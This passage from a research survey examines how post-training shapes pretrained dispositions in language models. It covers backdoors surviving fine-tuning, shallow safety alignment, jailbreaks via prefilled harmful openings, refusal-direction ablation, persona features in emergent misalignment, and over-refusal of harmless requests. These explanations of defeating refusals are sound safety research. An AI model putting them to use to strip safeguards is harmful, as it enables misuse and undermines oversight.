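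Latent behavior usually fails to meet the condition about prompts. If two models respond identically to every training prompt but only one has a backdoor, the KL penalty is the same for both, because the trigger never appears in training. The penalty therefore favors neither keeping nor removing the backdoor. The backdoor may survive anyway, because unused parts of a network can last a long time without pressure to change, as the deleted grammar rules did. Weight penalties and freezing differ because they restrict how the model can change on every prompt, including those with the trigger.

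The answer to the central question is therefore no, but separating capabilities from harmful behavior requires information that the old model alone doesn't provide. That information can come from a reward that penalizes manipulation, SFT answers written by someone frank, or a better-behaved reference model. The image classifiers show that developers can sometimes remove a behavior they haven't identified by preserving performance on clean examples while forcing the weights to change. This hasn't been tested on pretrained dispositions in language models.

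## How deep safety training reaches

Safety training directly targets a pretrained disposition by giving the model refusals to imitate or rewarding it for refusing harmful requests. Researchers have studied how far the resulting change extends through an answer, how easily further training undoes it, and which layers contain it.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They call safety alignment shallow when it mainly changes the base model's distribution over the first few tokens of an answer. To measure this, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. For request x and answer y, they computed the following divergence at each position k:

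KL(chat model's next token ‖ base model's next token), given x and the first k − 1 tokens of y.

The chat models' predictions diverged widely from the base models' over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were much closer to them after that.

A second experiment changed only the opening words of the answers. The base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the requests. Starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2.1 and 1.0 percent, about the same as the chat models' rates without any fixed opening (0 and 2.1 percent). The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training only had to make the opening likely.

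Standard training does little to change a model's behavior past the opening of its answer. SFT examples rarely include an answer that begins to help with a crime and then stops. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes a harmful continuation, so the reward can't penalize one.

Many ways of bypassing refusals work by getting the model past the first words of its reply. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent. Further training also easily undid the refusals. Six update steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate for Llama 2's chat version from 1.5 to 87.9 percent and changed its predictions for the first tokens most.

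The divergence alone may exaggerate how shallow the training is. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, so any two models' predictions have less room to differ. The experiments with supplied openings avoid this problem because they count harmful answers.

### Why the change stays near the beginning

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute shallow alignment to a next-token predictor's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. They define a base model as autoregressively consistent on a dataset if, for every text in it and every ε > 0, after some position the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

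They define alignment as shallow when the aligned model's predictions are close to the training data over the first few tokens and close to the base model's predictions beyond some later position. They assume the first condition and derive the second from the training gradients.

In SFT, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later word a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.99 on the first word and only 0.01 on the later one. Lyu and colleagues prove that, late in the answer, the gradient of the model's predicted probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. The same argument applies to DPO.

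Real models meet the assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound equals C, which the gradient could never exceed anyway. The proof therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It also describes only the start of training. Once the opening of a refusal is likely, its gradient shrinks too, so longer training could in principle affect later tokens more.

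If consistency is the cause, answers should also be vulnerable after their beginning. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even when the refusal had already run long. So a long refusal does not prove that the model would return to refusing after a lapse.

### Recognition of harm later in the answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it as harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave chat models the first 25 tokens of harmful answers, and refusal rates fell from about 100 percent to below 10 percent, including for OpenAI's gpt-oss. When the researchers interrupted longer harmful answers with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, most of the well-aligned models refused more than 95 percent of the time. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet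 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with it the model refused over 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens.

To find out what the marker had changed, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations at that point. The probes separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 percent accuracy across several model families. Probes on the latest word of the answer were less accurate. Activations for the two kinds of conversation overlapped right after the user's request and became easier to separate as the answer went on.

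These results are compatible with shallow alignment. The marker puts the model back at the start of a turn, where its refusal training applies, but with the harmful text in its context. Without the marker, the model has the information but does not act on it.

The probes don't show that safety training created this information, since a base model may well have learned to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones by reading the web. One of the DeepSeek models refused less reliably when the marker appeared, yet a probe still detected nearly all harmful answers. A model can evidently be good at recognizing harm, which is a capability, even when its disposition to refuse is weak.

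### Elasticity

Because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, some researchers suspect that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior when they are trained further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it. A model of limited size that must compress several datasets saves the most bits by fitting the largest one well.

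Suppose a model is pretrained on a large dataset, aligned on a much smaller one, and then fine-tuned on a still smaller set of new examples. Under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed, Ji and colleagues prove that as the set of new examples grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens faster than its compression of the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of the size of the pretraining dataset divided by that of the alignment dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

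But the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, regardless of order, so it can't explain why a model would return to what it learned first. It implies only that a model easily loses what it learned from small datasets. When a model is trained on datasets one after another, the most recent often has the most influence. In the grammar experiment, for instance, long pretraining had taught the network rules that fine-tuning quickly removed from its output.

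Ji and colleagues also looked for resistance experimentally. They saved a checkpoint after each third of an SFT run and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then paired the checkpoints and trained each on the other's answers. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The difference in loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

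The loss might be lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers are more predictable or because the later checkpoints had received more training, rather than because the model is biased toward its earlier state. Comparing each loss with a checkpoint's loss on its own answers would help separate these explanations.

A second experiment tested how quickly models revert. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models with less of it. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

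The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

Ordinary forgetting and relearning could explain much of this. The second dataset taught the opposite behavior, so safety would have fallen even if pretraining had no influence, and the decline would have slowed once the model had learned the new behavior. Larger models and those with more pretraining may also learn any new data faster. A safer model has a higher loss on unsafe answers, which could make its first updates larger. Larger updates might explain why it changes faster, but not why it ends up less safe.

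A stronger test would fine-tune a safe model on neutral text and check whether it moved toward the base model's behavior. Another would teach a base model an unusually harmful habit and check whether it was as easy to remove as safety training. Until someone runs such tests, the experiments mainly show that a few hundred contrary examples can undo safety training on several thousand. This could happen without any pull back toward the base model, because unused representations erode slowly and whatever produced the old behavior may still be there when the new training begins.

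### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Shallow refusals and the easy reversal of safety training both fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a format. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023, after finding that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant.

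Critics have complained that "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity as C(T, δ), but for programs that can also use a model with weights θ. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small when θ is a pretrained model.

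No general method can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones. Each program contained a prompt, some compressed training examples or the weights of a small adapter. Without these programs, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of grade-school mathematics problems in a test set. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

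The base version of SmolLM3 3B needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best performance on the mathematics problems. After post-training, a program of about 10,000 bits was enough to reach most of the achievable performance, though the post-training data had included training examples for the same benchmark.

This restatement answers some objections better than others. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) argued that models keep improving with more fine-tuning data, which should not happen if they already have the capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can need little information to perform well, even if it needs a lot to perform at its best. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only a model's output layer did not produce good mathematical reasoning, and concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial.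 The reply is that short programs can act on other parts of the network and do much better.

However, the new definition sets no threshold for how short the program or how good the score must be, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The experiments also cover only capabilities. A change that takes a few hundred bytes to describe can still matter a lot if it determines whether a model helps with a crime.

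### Changes to judgment and to early layers

Post-training can also change a model's answers to factual questions without teaching it new facts. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. One task was to identify whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured performance with d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

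Probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. It helped on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B got most of them wrong, with a d′ of −0.88, and SFT raised this to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. Probes on the base model had already distinguished true from false statements perfectly, so SFT taught the model to use information it already represented.

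To find where the change occurred, Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching. When judging who wrote textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59. The opposite hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2 7B, the first six layers from the SFT model were enough to reproduce its full loss of accuracy. The improvement on negated statements depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

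The hybrids show which weights can carry the change, but not necessarily where the model computes it. Some scored above or below both source models, which suggests that combining the models had its own effects. Swapping activations at selected words located the change more precisely. From the middle layers onward, the base and SFT models differed in the activations after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the text itself also contributed.

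Laubrock then tested whether training data could determine the direction of such a change. Adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations raised OLMo 2's d′ on newspaper articles to 2.18. On chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship differ, d′ fell to −0.58. Probes could still distinguish the messages about as well as before.

These findings support the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that post-training mostly uses existing knowledge, but they count against the idea that post-training changes only style or the last stages of processing. Changes to early layers could likewise alter a disposition while preserving the information behind it.

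### Stitching in the base model

Sharma and Trivedi (2026) applied stitching to safety training in *Representational Inertia*. For every generated token, they replaced a chat model's activations at a chosen layer with its base model's activations for the same text, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. This amounts to running the base model's lower layers followed by the chat model's upper ones.

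On 100 harmful requests, all six chat models refused less often as the swap moved to later layers. The refusal rate fell halfway to the base model's when the swap came at about 31 percent of the network's depth in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, 35 percent in OLMo 2 13B, 58 percent in Qwen2.5 14B, 75 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, and 88 percent in Tülu 3 8B. Most of the stitched models still wrote coherent text, though Llama 2 often did not when the swap came later than about 30 percent.

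The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the drop in refusals. At layer 10 of Llama 2, the swap cut refusals to 28 percent, while random noise of the same size left them at 98 percent. Swapping activations only for the prompt, and not for the generated words, left Llama 2 still refusing, whatever the depth of the swap.

A reversal at some layer does not prove that safety training changed only the layers below it, because the later layers may also have changed but be unable to restore a refusal from the base model's activations. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also put the chat model's lower layers under the base model's upper ones. In Qwen2.5 7B and Tülu 3, the chat model's lower layers were enough to produce refusals at about the depth where the original swap had removed them. In Llama 2 and Tülu 3, however, the reverse swap did not fully reproduce the chat model's level of sycophancy at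 any depth.

The swap's effect also depended on the training method. When the researchers used LoRA to teach the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse, the swap reversed the refusals at layers 12 to 20 of 32. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it reversed them only at layers 30 and 31 or not at all, and the model then mostly wrote nonsense instead of complying.

Stitching can also seem to recover something the fine-tuned model no longer has, because the base model may supply it. Sharma and Trivedi tested this on a model from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Swapping in the original model's activations at layer 6 raised the edited model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 31 to 63 percent. They then showed the original model the same questions with the answers in a different order. The stitched model's answers had come from the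 original model, since it chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61 percent of the time and the letter that was correct in its own version only 13 percent of the time.

The altered model did retain some knowledge, because its accuracy rose from 31 to 49 percent when the researchers removed a direction they had calculated using only that model. For refusals, too, a successful swap shows that the chat model's later layers can process the base model's activations, but not that the chat model still produces such activations.

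### Training for deeper safety

Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This makes a model more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer, but the effect fades. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B this way, then gave it 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 1.3 percent for the original model. Lyu and colleagues instead inserted harmful passages at random points in refusals and trained on the ones most likely to make the model respond harmfully.

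Sharma and Trivedi compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same 70 harmful requests. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the activations that cause harmful answers, and trains the model to refuse despite them. Their own method does the same with activations inserted from the base model. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs for the trained models. The third column covers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and the last gives scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

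| Additional training | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless questions answered | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 87.6 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary refusals | 68.5 | 85.6 | 66.5 |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 76.8 | 74.4 | 59.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 88.2 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Stitched activations | 74.6 | 77.1 | 65.0 |

Results for most methods varied by several points between runs, so the differences among the middle rows are uncertain. The method that made the model refuse the most jailbreaks also made it refuse most of the harmless questions and follow instructions less well. But the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 67.4 to 67.3 percent.

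None of these methods made refusals independent of the lower layers in every model. When the researchers kept the base model's activations in place for the whole answer, Llama 3.1 refused 98 percent of harmful requests after latent adversarial training and 65 percent after training with stitched activations. Llama 2 refused less than 5 percent after any of the methods.

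## Refusal and persona directions in a model's activations

Researchers can change what a model tends to do without training it, by editing its activations. If an edit switches a disposition on or off without changing what the model knows, the disposition and the knowledge are separable in at least that sense. Most of this work concerns refusal.

### The refusal direction

For each token, a language model passes a list of several thousand numbers from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds its output to the numbers. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers.

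Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. They then computed a difference in means:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

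Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r. The researchers kept the r that best switched refusal on and off in separate test prompts while barely changing the model's other behavior.

To induce refusal, they added r to the activations at the layer it came from. To prevent refusal, they removed the part of every activation x that lies along r, at every layer. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

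x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) on harmful instructions and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then the difference r is (4, 0), and the unit vector r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r moves the activation of a harmless prompt from (1, 3) to (5, 3), and removing the direction moves that of a harmful prompt from (6, 3) to (0, 3). The second number, which might represent the topic, stays at 3 in both cases.

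Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing every weight matrix that writes to the activations. This raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers on a standard test from 7.0 to 79.2 percent. The edit required no further training or examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues describe its effect on other capabilities as minimal.

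This is good evidence that refusal is separable from knowledge. It also shows that safety training had left the ability to do harm in place. The edit contains no information about how to commit a crime, so the models already had the knowledge they used in their harmful answers.

The edit didn't remove all of the model's caution. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9 percent of the time without its default system prompt and 22.6 percent of the time with the prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The result also doesn't show that a habit from pretraining would be as easy to isolate as refusal, which comes mostly from post-training.

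### Base and post-trained models compared

If post-training changes a model's dispositions but keeps its knowledge, the directions and locations associated with dispositions should change, while those associated with knowledge should stay the same. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

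To locate factual knowledge, they gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then replaced its activation at one layer and token with the activation from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France." If this shifted the model's output toward "true", they counted the location as storing the knowledge. The resulting maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

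Activations from the base model nearly always worked when the researchers inserted them into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations and added new ones. The maps are coarse because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps.

Post-training also preserved the direction that separates true from false statements. A probe built from the base model's direction was 95.9 percent accurate at classifying statements about cities using Llama Instruct's activations, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe built from Instruct's own direction. Adding the base direction to Instruct's activations flipped its true-or-false answers about as well as adding its own direction did.

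Refusal was different. The table shows Llama Instruct's refusal rate, in percent, when the researchers used refusal directions from different models. The SFT model is another developer's fine-tune of the same base model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Llama Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| SFT model | 36 | 98 |
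| Base model | 95 | 8 |

This is the pattern one would expect if fine-tuning works as intended. But the base model's refusal direction had little effect even there, since removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent. A poor estimate of the direction could also explain the poor transfer. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues showing that a chat model's refusal direction does work in its base model. The base model can therefore already respond to that direction, and post-training may mainly teach the model when to activate it.

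### More than one kind of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including responses to incomplete questions, to tasks beyond the model's abilities and to questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, though some pairs were close to 0.

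Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. At the strength the researchers used for Gemma, the model refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 percent of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Some made it stress that it was not human, and others made it express confusion or cite the law. Adding a direction thus makes a model more likely to refuse but no better at judging which requests it should refuse.

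The effect of removing a direction depended more on which direction the researchers chose. In Gemma, directions computed from a single kind of refusal reversed between 0 and 14 percent of refusals across a mixed set of requests, while one computed from all 11 kinds reversed 81 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 14 to 39 percent and 70 percent. One direction can therefore still remove most refusals if it is computed from sufficiently varied examples.

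Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to particular topics or styles.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar structure when they compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unverifiable, another asked for something sensitive, and the other two were answerable versions of these. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

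Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The two kinds of refusal differed most in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model determines whether to refuse before it determines why. If so, removing what the two directions share could also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. This remains a conjecture, because they tested the directions' effect on behavior only by adding them.

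Recognizing harm also appears to be distinct from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. This matches the earlier finding that models that continue a harmful answer often still represent it as harmful.

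### Refusal and persona

A model may represent a request as one to refuse and still answer it, depending on its persona, meaning the character or type of author it is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting prompts that told a model to be an open, thorough expert with prompts that told it to be evasive. Adding this direction cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. More than half of the resulting answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off topic.

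The persona direction was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal direction. When the researchers removed the persona direction at a later layer, the refusal rate recovered to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction had no effect. Strengthening the refusal direction helped only if they did it after the point where they had added the persona. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but that its persona determines whether the refusal reaches the output.

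The direction may represent willingness to answer more than it represents a persona, because some of the evasive prompts directly told the model to refuse and some of the others told it not to.

### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Personas may also explain why emergent misalignment spreads beyond the subject of the training data. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, including malicious and reckless ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice then favors any change that makes such answers more likely. One such change is to strengthen a persona that would give bad advice, which is easy because the persona already exists. The persona's other habits then also appear in conversations unrelated to code or medicine.

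Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this account in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of the model's pretraining data. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each one.

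The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, activated mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several other features with strong effects activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

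Two further results support the account. When OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, their written reasoning sometimes described the model as playing another character, such as a "bad boy". After SFT on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't be just the loss of safety training.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a few hundred harmless examples are enough to reverse the misalignment. They took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterward, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5 percent misaligned.

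But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on good advice about another subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehavior while leaving more of the habit of writing insecure code.

### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

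Wang and colleagues identified their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead extracted a persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model after each of two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

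Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and summarized the differences for each subject as a subspace, meaning all combinations of four directions. The overlap between two subjects' subspaces averaged 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker similarly across the four subjects.

Nadaf then ran three tests of the shared structure. The first removed it from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The second removed it from the weight gradient, the signal training uses to change each weight. The third added it to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

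| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Removed from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Added to the original model's activations | 0.0 | 45.4 |

Removing a random subspace from the activations left the rate at 27.5 percent, and adding a random vector to the original model produced no misalignment. The persona subspace was therefore enough to cause misalignment in this model, and misalignment did not form without it.

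The second intervention stopped the trained matrices from changing along the persona subspace, but it failed because they could still change in other directions that led the model to use the persona. A direction in the activations may therefore reveal little about the weights. The two interventions aren't exactly comparable, because the experiments on gradients trained fewer of the model's matrices than those on activations.

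Blocking the persona also stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. This result leaves open whether the intervention removed a tendency toward recklessness or the ability to represent a reckless character at all, which a model needs to write a convincing villain. In a related experiment, Nadaf kept fine-tuning from changing the weights in directions associated with misalignment. Misalignment fell slightly, but the model also became worse at portraying a bad author on request. Its preference for text that fit the character, measured in log-probability, dropped from 9.31 to 3.50.

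The experiment is strong evidence about the cause of emergent misalignment in one model. It does not show that a developer can block the persona without losing anything useful, because Nadaf did not run general capability tests on the model with the persona blocked.

### Whether the personas come from pretraining

The subspace existed before harmful fine-tuning, but it did not necessarily come from pretraining. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already gone through post-training, which could have created or sharpened it.

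Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide some evidence that the misalignment persona originates in pretraining. They took a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added random directions. The effect is small, but a direction is unlikely to work in both models unless they inherited something in common.

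In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the text behind such personas. They first identified features that cause misalignment in four open models. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responded to attempts to make a chatbot act "evil" or "uncensored". Steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, and others shared only a sarcastic or mocking tone.

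More training on these documents did not reliably bring out the personas, though it might be expected to if the documents had taught the models those personas. The researchers paired the documents with suitable user prompts and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a run where 32 percent of answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers and less than 10 percent incoherent ones. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0 percent misaligned answers.

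Both the content and the form of the documents therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain does not do because nobody in it is answering as an assistant. They could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of a language model's phrasing. They also used the million documents in place of the models' actual pretraining data, which is not public. A document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. Filtering such documents out before pretraining would be a more direct test, but the researchers could not afford to run it.

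### Controlling a direction and removing a disposition

An edit controls a disposition if it changes the behavior while in place, but removes it only if the behavior stays away when the edit ends, the context changes or someone trains the model a little further. Steering doesn't meet the standard for removal because it leaves the weights unchanged. In one of Vetter and colleagues' experiments, strengthening a feature tied to the assistant's identity cut a Llama model's misalignment rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent, but nothing would prevent the misalignment from returning once the steering stopped.

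Editing these directions often gives only partial control over behavior. In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace while an already misaligned model was answering eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. In a model that Drake and Eberstadt had fine-tuned on openly harmful advice, removing the persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. Either the fine-tuned models had other mechanisms that produced the same behavior, or the edits missed part of the persona.

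Nadaf also tried to remove the persona from the weights permanently by clearing its directions from the matrices that write to the activations. To test this, Nadaf added the persona back to the activations at increasing strengths. The misbehavior returned once the added persona reached the same strength as in the unedited model, whereas it should have required a greater strength if the edit had removed the disposition. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97 percent of it lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

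Subtracting a direction during fine-tuning can strengthen the associated behavior. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from a model's activations while fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24 to 50 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version, while subtracting random directions did not raise them. One possible reason is that subtraction pushes the activations' component along the direction past zero, and the model learns to compensate by pushing it back. Nadaf's method set this component to zero instead.

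The persona's role also depends on how a developer fine-tunes the model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent when they fine-tuned all the weights on the same data. They suggest that LoRA strengthens a general persona as a shortcut because its capacity is limited, and that full fine-tuning can learn the narrow task without doing this. A direction that controls a behavior in one model may therefore matter little in another trained on the same examples.

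Removal may still be possible despite these failures. Nadaf's edits all used the same simple method to translate activation directions into weight changes, and this method largely missed the weight directions in which fine-tuning had concentrated its changes. Nadaf did not try editing those directions after training. Other researchers have instead searched the weights for a small set that produces harmful responses.

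## Whether harmful behavior has its own weights

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether harmful behavior has its own weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced harmful answers by deleting at most about one weight in 100,000. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety, and found none.

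### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each weight W, they then computed a signed importance score,

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes L by about −I(W). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so deleting it would raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers averaged the scores over all the answers and listed the weights with the most negative averages.

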